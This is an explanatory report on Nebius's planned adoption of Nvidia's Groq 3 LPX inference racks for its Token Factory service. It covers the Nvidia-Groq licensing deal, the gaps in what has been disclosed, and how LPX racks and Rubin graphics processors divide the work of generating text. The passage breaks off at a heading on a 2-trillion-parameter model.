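# Nebius's adoption of the Nvidia Groq 3 LPX inference system

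## Nebius, Nvidia and the Groq technology

The Nvidia Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips that makes AI models write text faster. On 24 August 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, announced that the system was in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, was the first AI cloud to adopt it. Nebius plans to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running open and custom AI models through a programming interface.

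Nvidia announced the news at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. In its press release, Nvidia markets the system mainly for agents, AI systems that complete a task through many model calls and uses of tools (NVIDIA, 2026). Agents have a particular need for faster text because of how a language model produces an answer.

### Inference and its two phases

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers usually quote speed and price in tokens.

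Every request passes through two phases. In the context phase, also called prefill, the model processes the prompt. A chatbot's prompt may be a single question, but an agent's can be far longer. Nebius's post on the adoption lists large codebases and the accumulated state of a long exchange among the inputs a model has to handle. All of this text exists before the model starts, so the hardware can work on many tokens at once.

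In the generation phase, or decode, the model normally has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the ones before it. A user experiences the context phase as a pause before the answer begins, and the generation phase as the speed at which the text then appears.

According to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026), 100 tokens per second feels fast enough to a human reader but is very slow for agents that constantly exchange messages with one another. The article gives a target of up to 1,500 tokens per second for communication between agents.

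A coding agent reads a file, proposes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and it must finish each step before starting the next. Nebius describes dozens of sequential model calls for a single task, and Nvidia's release mentions hundreds or thousands of inference steps. If an agent makes 40 calls in a row and writes 500 tokens in each, it writes 20,000 tokens in all. The writing alone takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second and about 13 seconds at 1,500. Nobody reads most of those tokens, so the user spends that time waiting for the end result.

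Nebius describes the latency (the delay at each step) as compounding across the workflow. The delays add up rather than multiply, but with enough steps the sum is large. The example also counts only the time spent generating text. Faster generation does not shorten the time needed to read the prompts and run the tests, and calls that do not depend on each other can run in parallel.

Because the two phases make different demands, a cloud provider can run them on different hardware. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026), the graphics processors in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack process the context, and the LPX rack beside it speeds up generation. LPX therefore supplements Nvidia's main system rather than replacing it.

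### Nebius and its origin in Yandex

Nebius is what the industry calls a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out computing power for AI. The older clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host websites, databases and most other kinds of business software. The best-known neocloud is the American company CoreWeave. 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Nebius's second-quarter results, groups the two companies together and says they compete on quick delivery, flexible contracts and software tuned for training and inference.

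Nebius split from Yandex, the Russian internet group, in 2024 and has since become a specialist in AI computing under its founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh. Its customers include large technology companies, some of which run their own clouds. 金融界 mentions long-term agreements with Microsoft and Meta, and GuruFocus' *Microsoft-Backed Nebius Just Fired a Shot at Amazon and Google* values the Microsoft contract at up to $19.4 billion.

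Under these contracts, a customer such as Microsoft takes computing capacity in bulk and decides what to run on it, whereas a Token Factory customer sends a request to a model that Nebius already operates and gets tokens back. At launch, according to GuruFocus, the available models included OpenAI's GPT-oss, Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are open models, meaning their developers publish the trained weights and any provider may run them.

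That last point partly explains the interest in LPX. If several clouds offer the same open model on the same Nvidia graphics processors, they can compete on little besides price and reliability. Hardware that produces the same model's answers several times faster would give a provider something else to sell. Nvidia makes this pitch fairly openly in its release, which offers cloud companies "differentiated compute". The advantage lasts only until other clouds install the same racks.

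### How Nvidia came to sell a Groq design

Groq (no relation to Grok, the AI model from SpaceX) started in 2016 as a designer of inference chips. It called its chip the language processing unit, or LPU, and also ran a cloud service, GroqCloud, where developers could use models running on LPUs. It was a small competitor of Nvidia. Groq claimed on its website that LPUs were up to ten times more energy-efficient than graphics processors at running large language models.

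On 24 December 2025 Nvidia and Groq announced an agreement that Groq described as a non-exclusive licence for its inference technology, which leaves Groq free to license the same technology to others. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, would move to Nvidia with other members of the team. Groq would stay independent, with Simon Edwards as its new chief executive, and GroqCloud would keep running. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported the same day that Nvidia would integrate the chip design into future products.

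Groq's statement did not include a price. Press reports put the deal at about $20 billion, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing unnamed sources close to the deal, called that figure accurate. It was nearly three times Groq's valuation of almost $7 billion in a funding round a few months earlier. Axios also reported that around 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia, and that most shareholders would receive payouts based on the $20 billion valuation, although no equity changed hands. About 85% of the money was due up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year.

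Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records $13.0 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion, including interest, payable within a year, for a total of about $17 billion. This is less than the $20 billion that Nvidia is commonly said to have paid Groq in December. The employees' shares may explain the difference. Axios reported that staff who moved to Nvidia would have their unvested Groq shares paid out in Nvidia stock that vests over time, and accountants generally book such pay as an employment cost rather than as part of the purchase price.

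According to the same note in the accounts, Nvidia bought no equity, no existing products and no customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on the estimated cost of recreating it, a method that probably understates what the design could earn. It booked another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that remains after a buyer has valued the assets it can identify. Nvidia attributes this goodwill, roughly 85% of the recorded value, mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology.

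The US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) had already drawn a similar conclusion in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dated 19 March 2026. They argued that Nvidia had effectively acquired Groq and had apparently chosen the form of the deal to avoid the antitrust review that normally precedes a merger. They held that a non-exclusive licence is worth much less to any other chip company once the engineers who would improve the technology work for Nvidia. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been in talks with Groq about its chips and that the talks ended after the deal.

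The senators are wrong to say in their letter that Nvidia acquired all of Groq's assets, since Groq kept its customers and cloud service. The accounts and the Axios report both support what they say about Groq's staff. The senators asked Nvidia to answer their questions by 3 April, including who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. They also noted that American regulators can review such a deal after the fact and judge it by its substance.

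Before the deal, cloud companies could get fast inference from Groq without buying from Nvidia. Those that want the new generation of the LPU now buy it from Nvidia, which also supplies Nebius's graphics processors. This makes adoption easier for Nebius, because the new racks fit a system it is installing anyway, but it also deepens its dependence on one vendor.

On 16 March 2026, less than twelve weeks after the licence, Nvidia presented LPX racks at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, as one of five kinds of rack in the Vera Rubin platform (NVIDIA, 2026). Vera Rubin is Nvidia's current generation of data-centre hardware, with separate racks for graphics processors, central processors, storage and networking. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) noted that the LPU was a late addition, the seventh chip in a platform that Nvidia had previously described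 as having six. New processors usually take years to develop, so Groq's engineers had presumably done much of the work before they joined Nvidia. Nvidia uses the names "Groq" and "LPU" under licence.

"Full production" refers to manufacturing, and a rack can reach that stage well before a cloud company has installed it and opened it to customers. In March, Nvidia announced that all seven chips of the platform were in full production, while CRN reported that customers could get the LPX rack in the second half of 2026. Nvidia later said at its GTC Taipei event that production shipments of Vera Rubin would begin in the fall, and in August it said LPX itself was in full production.

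### Groq as a separate company

Groq remains a separate company, though Nvidia is sometimes said to have "bought" it, and is now listed among Nvidia's customers. Its business is now its own inference cloud, GroqCloud. According to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* ("The circle has closed", 2026), a Russian trade report, the December deal left GroqCloud outside Nvidia but with only a minimal staff.

The company has since rebuilt. In June 2026 Groq (2026) announced $650 million in new capital and a new leadership team under Adam Winter, who had replaced Edwards as chief executive. It reported 13 data centres on several continents and more than five million developer users, and said it would spend part of the money on installing LPX at its sites. In August Groq (2026) raised another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half what it was before most of its staff left. Nvidia, which licenses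 Groq's technology and is also its supplier, planned to invest in that round.

The same month, Groq joined Nvidia's Cloud Partner programme, which certifies companies to build and run Nvidia systems to Nvidia's standards. ServerNews observed at the time that Groq had not made clear whether this covered graphics processors or only LPUs. Groq settled this on 24 August by announcing that it would deploy both LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 in its cloud, working with the computer maker Dell. Nvidia's release lists Groq right after Nebius among the early adopters.

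Groq will compete with Nebius's Token Factory for the same developers and on the same hardware. Groq also says that it is the only team with experience running LPUs in production at scale. The claim is self-interested, and much of that experience presumably left with the staff who moved to Nvidia. Still, Groq has run a public service on earlier LPUs for years, while Nebius, though the first to adopt the LPX, is new to LPUs.

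### Events from December 2025 to August 2026

- **24 December 2025:** Groq and Nvidia announce the non-exclusive licence. Ross, Madra and most of the staff go to Nvidia.
- **16 March 2026:** Nvidia presents the LPX rack as part of the Vera Rubin platform.
- **19 March 2026:** Senators Warren and Blumenthal question Nvidia about the deal.
- **By early June 2026:** Nvidia says that production shipments of Vera Rubin will start in the fall.
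- **22 June 2026:** Groq announces $650 million in new capital for its inference cloud.
- **Mid-August 2026:** Groq becomes an Nvidia Cloud Partner; ServerNews reports it on 14 August.
- **17 August 2026:** Groq announces a further $350 million, with planned participation from Nvidia.
- **24 August 2026:** Nvidia declares LPX in full production and names Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq announces that it will deploy the system too.

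## What Nebius has promised, to whom and by when

Nebius plans to install LPX racks beside its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and let developers use them through Token Factory's existing programming interface. It announced the plan without a launch date, a price or a list of models.

### The offer

In its post on the adoption, Nebius says both racks "will run on the same Token Factory platform" its customers already use, and that the new hardware will at first support "a subset of models". Nebius describes moving a workload to LPX as "a model-selection change, not a migration" for a team with live traffic on the service. The team would keep its code libraries, supplier and billing arrangements.

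This is believable because a program using such a service sends an endpoint only the name of a model, the prompt and a few settings. The developer does not choose the chips that run the model and often doesn't know which they are. If Nebius gives the LPX version of a model its own name, a developer can switch to it by changing the name in the request, and can switch back the same way if the result disappoints.

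Nebius has promised LPX only for a "subset of models", which may not include the one a customer already uses. If a company runs its coding agent on a DeepSeek model and Nebius starts LPX with Gemma 4 31B, the Google model that Nvidia used for its speed record, the company would have to move its agent to a different and perhaps weaker model to use LPX. It would also have to rewrite the prompts it had tuned for the old model and test everything again. That is still a model-selection change, but it takes much longer than editing one line. Nebius has also not said whether LPX will run versions of open models that customers have trained themselves.

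A smaller gap is that Nebius has not explicitly said that function calling, structured output and safety guardrails will work on LPX. It mentions autoscaling and observability as part of the first LPX offer, but says only that Token Factory already has the other three features, implying that they will work on LPX too. They probably will, since the platform is the same, but an agent that cannot call functions is of little use, so a developer should confirm this before planning around it.

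### What Token Factory already does

Nebius launched Token Factory in November 2025 as the successor to Nebius AI Studio. In the launch release, Nebius said in one place that the service supported more than 60 open models and in another that it supported more than 40. It has added others since. Webull's machine-translated account of Nebius's results call for the second quarter of 2026 reports that Token Factory had supported several leading open models from the day they were released.

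Customers can reach these models through a serverless or a dedicated endpoint. On a serverless endpoint, many customers share the hardware, which suits uneven or modest traffic. A dedicated endpoint reserves capacity for one customer, and Nebius aims for latency below one second on it. Autoscaling adds machines when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. Observability lets the customer see how fast the model responds, how often requests fail and how much they are using.

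Function calling and structured output matter most to people who build agents. Function calling lets the model request a tool, such as a web search or a set of software tests, in a form that the customer's program can carry out. Structured output keeps the answer in a fixed format, usually JSON, so that the next program can read it reliably.

Customers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) and host the result on the same service. Nebius offers full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The interface is compatible with OpenAI's, so a company with software written for OpenAI's models can try an open model with few changes to its code.

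Much of the rest of the launch release covers corporate buyers' concerns. Nebius offers inference in European or American data centres with no retention of customer data. It also offers single sign-on for staff and security certifications, including two for health information. The service is evidently meant for businesses, some in regulated industries, that want to replace a proprietary model with an open one.

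It is harder to establish how many such businesses use Token Factory. Neither company gave a customer count or named a Token Factory customer when they announced the LPX plan. On the results call, Nebius said that the developer community around Tavily, its web-search service for agents, had grown from 1 million people in February to more than 2.5 million. Those developers build agents and are an obvious audience for LPX, but such communities include many people who pay nothing, and Tavily's users don't have to use Token Factory.

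### The intended customers

Nebius aims its LPX offer at developers of multi-agent systems, real-time coding assistants and latency-sensitive reasoning applications. In a multi-agent system, one agent often has to wait for another to finish writing. A programmer using a coding assistant waits while it works. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, all of it during the generation phase.

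Nvidia has a fairly narrow market in mind too. According to Deep News' *Nvidia Confirms Groq Racks Will Go Live This Year*, Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said on a conference call that LPX would let providers offer "a premium service tier" to the customers who care most about latency, and meet the service-level agreements they require. (A service-level agreement is a contract that sets a minimum standard, such as a maximum delay, and usually a penalty for missing it.) Deep News also reports that Jensen Huang said in March he would give Groq chips a quarter of the data-centre space he devotes to programming work, and fill the rest with Vera Rubin.

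Harris's premium tier seems to conflict with Nebius's post, where Nebius offers developers "speed, scale, and lowest token cost" in a heading. The two could both be true if LPX made very fast tokens cheaper but they still cost more than ordinary ones. But Nebius published no price with the heading, and Nvidia is telling cloud companies they can charge extra. A buyer should expect to pay more per token on LPX until Nebius publishes a price that shows otherwise.

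The offer covers only Token Factory. Nebius has not offered to rent out whole LPX racks, as it does with graphics processors, so it has promised nothing to companies that want to run their own software on LPUs. Neither Nebius nor Nvidia connected LPX with Nebius's large contracts to supply capacity to Microsoft and Meta.

### Plan, purchase or deployment

Press accounts differ on how far the deal has gone. Nvidia used the most careful wording, writing in its 24 August release that Nebius "plans to bring" LPX to Token Factory. StorageReview, a trade publication on data-centre hardware, kept that wording. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nebius had signed on as the first customer to commit to the chip, which suggests a contract. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* went furthest, describing a purchase and a deployment already in progress.

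| Source | Wording on Nebius | Stage implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "plans to bring" LPX to Token Factory | Intention |
| Nebius | first "to adopt"; LPX "will run" on Token Factory | Decision made, service still to come |
| StorageReview | first partner to deploy, "with plans to bring" | Intention |
| SiliconANGLE | first customer "to commit" | Order or agreement |
| Techzine | first "to purchase"; "is deploying" | Order placed, installation under way |

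The companies' own words deserve more weight. The three trade publications were all covering the same announcement and none offers separate evidence of an order, so their stronger verbs are probably paraphrase. Techzine's article also contains an error. Its introduction presents Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers, but it later says CoreWeave is using Nvidia's Spectrum-X Multiplane networking and SpaceXAI is taking Vera central processors. Nvidia's blog matches the later description and credits only Nebius with adopting LPX.

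"Adopt" can mean that a company has chosen a product, ordered it, installed it or put it to work. In Nvidia's release, Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, spoke of "bringing it to production", which doesn't specify the stage either. Neither company has said that Nebius has signed a firm order, though it quite possibly has, as it would be odd for Nvidia to give a company such prominence without one.

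At the end of the release, Nvidia states that many of the products and features it describes "will be offered on a when-and-if-available basis", that nothing there is a commitment, and that it accepts no liability for late delivery. Technology companies routinely attach such notices, and this one covers Nvidia's products rather than Nebius's service. But Nebius cannot open the service until Nvidia delivers the racks, so a holdup at either company could delay a developer's product launch if it is scheduled around LPX.

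### Where the end-of-2026 date comes from

Several press reports say Nebius will be running LPX before the end of 2026, but neither Nvidia's release nor Nebius's post gives that date. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year* attributes it to CNBC, which reported that the racks would enter service at Nebius "later this year", alongside Vera and Rubin processors. Deep News attributes the same statement to Harris without mentioning CNBC. The reports therefore seem to come from a single remark by an Nvidia executive.

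Harris would know when Nvidia expected to ship the racks. He is a less reliable source on when Nebius will open them to customers, which depends on Nebius's buildings, engineers and priorities. His remark, as Deep News reports it, is also ambiguous, because "availability" could refer to the racks or to the service. If Nebius received its first rack in December and admitted its first customer in February, Harris would still be correct if he meant the racks.

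The date fits the second-half window CRN reported in March for LPX. Nebius also plans to deploy Vera Rubin from the second half of 2026, and it needs NVL72 racks running before it can offer the combination it describes.

Nebius may have started a little behind other cloud providers in getting NVL72 racks. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that the racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, but did not list Nebius. These were presumably early units, since Nvidia had scheduled production shipments to start in the fall, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* expected mass production of the NVL72 to begin by the end of the third quarter. Nebius could still receive racks in the fall, though it would have little time to spare before the end of the year.

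After the hardware arrives, Nebius has to supply power and liquid cooling, connect the LPX racks to the NVL72 racks, prepare each model to run across both, and test the result under real traffic. Any of these steps can be delayed, and new data centres often open late for reasons unrelated to chips.

### The position in early December 2026

Nebius has less than four weeks left to meet its date of "later this year", and it does not appear to have announced an LPX launch so far. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence of a delay, because the date was vague and a cloud company can open a new endpoint to a few customers without telling the press. Token Factory's model list and documentation are better places to look for an LPX endpoint than the news, and a developer with an account can check them in a few minutes.

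Nebius has continued to invest in Token Factory's software, and on 1 October it announced the purchase of Inferize. According to *Nebius acquires Inferize to strengthen Nebius Token Factory's production inference stack* (2026), Inferize's technology shortens the time needed to launch and scale large models and makes better use of available capacity, and its systems engineers will join Nebius's inference work. This expertise would help Nebius get models running on LPX's unfamiliar chips, but it would be just as useful on graphics processors, so the purchase is weak evidence about the LPX schedule.

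### What the companies have not disclosed

A buyer who wanted to compare the offer with a rival's would find most of the necessary facts missing. Beyond the launch date, Nebius and Nvidia left out of their August announcements:

- how many LPX racks Nebius will install, and whether it is buying or leasing them;
- which data centres will house them, and in which countries;
- which models they will run, and with how long a prompt;
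- what a token will cost;
- whether customers will get serverless endpoints, dedicated ones or both;
- what limits on traffic will apply, and what speed Nebius will guarantee, if any;
- how much the agreement is worth, and how long it lasts.

The number of racks limits which models Nebius can offer. Each LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of memory on its chips. At one byte per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), Gemma 4 31B needs about 31 gigabytes, a quarter of a rack. Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters that Token Factory already offers, would nearly fill one. A model with a trillion parameters would need about eight racks, less whatever part of it stays on the graphics processors. Nvidia has planned for models this large, and according to CRN a customer can link more than 1,000 LPUs across several racks. But Nebius could meet the literal terms of its promise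 with one or two racks and a small model, and still have no LPX service for a customer who needs the largest open models.

The location of the racks matters mainly to European customers, who can use Token Factory to keep their data in the EU. Companies that rely on this could not use LPX if Nebius installed the first racks only in the United States. Small developers could try LPX on a shared serverless endpoint for the price of a few thousand tokens, but they could not afford it if Nebius offered only dedicated endpoints that reserve whole racks for single customers.

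### Whether Nebius is the first

The claim that Nebius is the "first AI cloud to adopt" LPX is accurate if it means that Nvidia's press release named Nebius before any other specialised AI cloud. The release named Groq's cloud next, and Groq announced its own plans for LPX the same day, so Nebius is first only in the order Nvidia named them. Both companies were describing plans, and either could be the first to serve a customer with LPX.

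Groq might well offer LPX first, given its years of running earlier LPUs. It also has a strong reason to hurry, because it is known for fast generation. Nebius has a broader business, so a late start with LPX could hurt it less. If "first" means the first cloud to offer Groq's kind of chip, Groq was first long before the licence.

The term "AI cloud" also excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell general cloud services, and companies such as OpenAI, which buy or rent computing power mainly to run their own models. Nebius could still be the first AI cloud in Nvidia's sense if one of them had agreed earlier to take Groq-based chips. In its August release, Nvidia did not name Amazon or OpenAI as an LPX customer, but said that the NVL72 and LPX serve "frontier model makers" as well as companies that host open models.

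OpenAI's interest in this kind of hardware is well documented. It was reportedly in talks with Groq until Nvidia's licence ended them, and it has since turned to Cerebras, which makes processors the size of an entire silicon wafer. Deep News reports that OpenAI promises 750 tokens per second in its "ultra-fast mode", which runs on Cerebras chips. Wccftech lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the leading customers for the NVL72. Because LPX extends that rack, Amazon is likely to buy it at some point, but this doesn't show that it has ordered any.

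The best hint of other buyers is the expected volume. Wccftech reports an estimate that Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles the racks, will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026 and another 10,000 in 2027. The 2026 racks would contain more than 1.5 million LPUs, and there would be half as many of them as the 12,000 NVL72 racks expected that year. Supply-chain estimates are often wrong, and this one predates the August announcement of full production. But even if the true number is a tenth as large, Nebius and Groq are unlikely to be taking all the racks. Other customers have probably placed orders that neither they nor Nvidia have made public.

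Cloud companies also have a growing choice of hardware for fast generation, some of it with Nvidia's support. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multi-year collaboration on 1 December in which Nvidia's GB300 systems process the prompt and Cerebras's CS-3 machines generate the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two. The companies gave no speed figures and named no customers, so it is too early to compare the combination with LPX. Earlier in the year, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, had announced its own plan to pair its racks with Cerebras chips. A competitor that wants to match Nebius on speed therefore doesn't have to wait for LPX racks.

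Developers benefit from Nebius being first only if they get access earlier. If switching is as easy as Nebius promises, the customers it wins could leave just as easily when a cheaper LPX service opens elsewhere.

### Signs that Nebius has delivered

Nebius is usually clear when a model is ready to use. When it added Nemotron 3 Super, Nebius announced that the model "is now available on Nebius Token Factory" and gave its size and maximum prompt length. A similar notice for LPX would settle most of the doubt. News that racks have shipped, or an invitation to join a waiting list, would not. The following signs are public, and the later ones are harder to produce without a working service:

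- Nebius announces that LPX is available now, and names the models it runs.
- Token Factory's model list includes an LPX version of at least one model, with a price per token.
- The documentation covers regions, traffic limits and the maximum prompt length, and confirms that function calling and structured output work.
- An ordinary customer can send a request to an LPX endpoint and get an answer, without special approval.
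- Artificial Analysis, the firm that measured Nvidia's speed record, or another outside tester publishes results from Nebius's public endpoint.
- A named customer reports that it runs production traffic on LPX.
- Nebius counts LPX in its quarterly results as installed capacity or as a source of revenue.

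## How LPX racks and graphics processors share the work

During generation, a model's speed depends mostly on how quickly the hardware can read the model's weights from memory. LPX racks hold weights in memory that is much faster but much smaller than a graphics processor's. This tradeoff determines which models Nebius can run on the racks and is why it still needs graphics processors beside them.

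### The memory-bandwidth bound

A graphics processor keeps a model's weights in HBM, memory stacked beside the chip, and fetches them again for every new token. It usually performs only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, a paper from Nvidia and Harvard, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of Nvidia's Rubin processors can perform 758 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If the processor serves a single user and each weight is one byte, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

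This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version. It counts the bytes of both the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. It then takes the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time, and adds the time that chips spend waiting for one another.

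An operator can raise the limit by storing the weights in fewer bits, since a model at 4 bits per weight has half as many bytes to read as the same model at 8 bits. Serving more users at once increases total output, because the hardware can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but it doesn't make any single user's text appear faster.

Memory bandwidth mostly doesn't limit the context phase. If the processor takes in 2,048 prompt tokens at a time, it uses each weight 2,048 times per read, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

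### What an LPX rack contains

An LPU holds its weights in on-chip memory (SRAM). According to Nvidia's product page, each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second (TB/s). The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's description of that processor and from a May 2026 technical post.

| | Rubin processor | NVL72 rack (72 processors) | LPU | LPX rack (256 LPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
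| Memory for weights | 288 GB HBM | 20,700 GB HBM | 0.5 GB SRAM | 128 GB SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 38,400 TB/s |
| Bandwidth between chips | 3.6 TB/s | about 260 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

Nvidia gives the LPX rack's memory bandwidth as 40 petabytes per second, rounded up. The rack can read its SRAM about 24 times as fast as an NVL72 rack can read its own memory, but the SRAM holds less than 1% as much. The LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, but a model that had to read its weights from DDR5 for every token would lose the benefit of the SRAM.

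The rack is liquid-cooled. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, written after the March presentation, described 32 trays of eight LPUs, for a total of 256. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes taller trays of sixteen, also totaling 256.

Capacity was an even bigger problem for Groq's earlier chip, which had about 230 megabytes of SRAM. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters took about 576 of those chips in nine racks. Together they held about 132 gigabytes, roughly what Nvidia now fits into one rack.

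### A 31-billion-parameter model

At 22 TB/s, one Rubin processor needs 1.4 milliseconds to read Gemma 4 31B's 31 gigabytes of 8-bit weights, so it can generate at most about 710 tokens per second for one user. In an LPX rack, every LPU reads its own share of the weights at the same time, so their bandwidths add up to 38,400 TB/s, which gives a limit of about 1.2 million tokens per second.

The speed measured on LPX was about 3,400 tokens per second. Reading the weights takes the rack only 0.8 microseconds per token. *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on Nvidia's Hot Chips talk, gives the rack's peak rate as 315 petaflops, at which the arithmetic takes about 0.2 microseconds per token. Something else must therefore be limiting the speed, and nearly all the remaining time probably goes on coordination. When many chips split a layer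 of the model, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can start.

Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, so each token requires 180 exchanges, which take 270 microseconds in total. That delay alone would limit the speed to about 3,700 tokens per second, however fast the memory. This limit is close to the measured speed partly by luck, because the 1.5-microsecond figure is an assumption about chips in general and the calculation ignores software techniques that produce several tokens in one pass.

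Comparing one Rubin processor with 256 LPUs also overstates LPX's advantage. The 72 processors of an NVL72 rack could share the same model, and their combined bandwidth would allow about 51,000 tokens per second. If their exchanges also took 1.5 microseconds, they would reach about 3,450 tokens per second, almost as many as LPX. For a model this small, most of LPX's advantage over a full rack of graphics processors must therefore come from faster coordination.

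Graphics processors seem to be slower at this. Tschand and colleagues measured a minimum delay of 7 microseconds for a transfer on a system of eight B200s, Nvidia's previous generation. The signal accounted for 2 microseconds, and starting the software routine took the other 5. At 7 microseconds each, 180 exchanges would keep Gemma below 800 tokens per second. This is only a rough guide to Rubin, which has quicker ways to synchronise, and good software can overlap some of the delay with other work.

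### The compiler's fixed schedule

On most hardware, chips arrange each data transfer when it is needed. The sender and receiver synchronise, pick a link, and wait if other data is using it. This preparation hardly matters for a large batch, because moving the data takes much longer. But fast generation requires very small batches, and according to Nvidia's technical post of 24 August, the preparation can then take more time than the chips save by splitting the work.

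LPX avoids most of this by scheduling everything in advance. A compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions for the chips, schedules what every LPU will do on each clock cycle. It also sets when each piece of data will leave, which of the chip's 96 links it will take and when it will arrive. An LPU can then send data without first requesting permission, and the receiving LPU uses it on the cycle it arrives.

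Such a plan works only if the hardware's timing never varies. The LPU therefore has no caches, which on other chips make some memory reads much slower than others. According to StorageReview, data moves across the chip exactly one step per clock cycle, so the compiler can calculate a travel time by subtracting one position from another. Each LPU in a rack has its own clock, and the links correct for the small differences between the clocks.

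The compiler also divides the work finely, so an LPU can send each 320-byte piece of data as soon as it is ready, while it computes the next. A system that waits for a whole matrix to finish before sending anything leaves its links idle during the computation.

The drawback is that someone has to compile and test each model for LPX before a customer can use it. Real traffic is also less regular than the schedule, because prompts differ in length and many models choose which weights to use as they run. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia had to find ways to fit these changing workloads into a fixed plan, and that it put a programmable chip between the LPUs and the graphics processors, which don't keep to the LPUs' timing. This work may be one reason Nebius is starting with only some of its models.

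### One request from prompt to answer

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN). Attention lets the model use the earlier text. It relies on the KV cache, which grows with every token and is different for each conversation. The FFN then processes each token separately and needs only its weights, which take up the same space however long the prompt is.

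The usual plan for large models is to run attention on the graphics processors and the FFN on LPX. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), the paper on the Step-3 model, had already described this split as a way to give each part the hardware that suits it. In Nvidia's version, a request goes through these steps:

1. Dynamo, Nvidia's routing software, sends the request to Rubin processors in the NVL72 rack, preferably to ones that already hold the KV cache from earlier in the conversation.
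2. The Rubin processors read the prompt and build the KV cache in their HBM.
3. To write the first token, they run the attention part of the first layer and send the result to the LPX rack.
4. The LPUs run the FFN part with the weights in their SRAM and send the output back.
5. The two racks repeat this for each remaining layer until the model has produced a token. They then start again at the first layer for the next token.

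The graphics processors also work during the generation phase. On its product page, Nvidia describes the two kinds of chip as "jointly computing every layer" for every output token. To keep both racks busy, the software splits requests into small groups, so the LPUs can work on one group while the graphics processors handle attention for another.

The racks exchange only a little data at a time, but they do so often. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) counts 116 crossings per token for DeepSeek-V3, two for each of the 58 layers that use the split. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so racks a kilometre apart would add almost 0.6 milliseconds to every token. Nebius will therefore have to put its LPX racks close to its NVL72 racks, and cannot use LPX in one data centre to speed up graphics processors in another.

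Some newer models need fewer crossings because most of their layers use a fixed amount of information rather than the whole text. Gemma 4 31B uses full attention in 10 of its 60 layers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large Nvidia model, uses it in 12 of 108. Tschand and colleagues propose running all the other layers entirely on LPX. They modeled a combined Rubin and LPX system and estimated that its highest speed per user would be 2.7 to 3.4 times that of graphics processors alone, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 times when every layer is split. Nvidia seems to be moving toward this design, since its August post describes transfers only once per full-attention layer.

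The same post lists two other arrangements. LPX can take over the KV cache after the context phase and run the whole generation phase, if the cache and the weights both fit in SRAM. Or, in speculative decoding, LPX can run a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead, while the large model on the graphics processors checks the predictions in a single pass. Speculative decoding can generate tokens faster than the simple bandwidth limit allows, because reading the large model's weights once may yield several tokens.

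### A 2-trillion-parameter model

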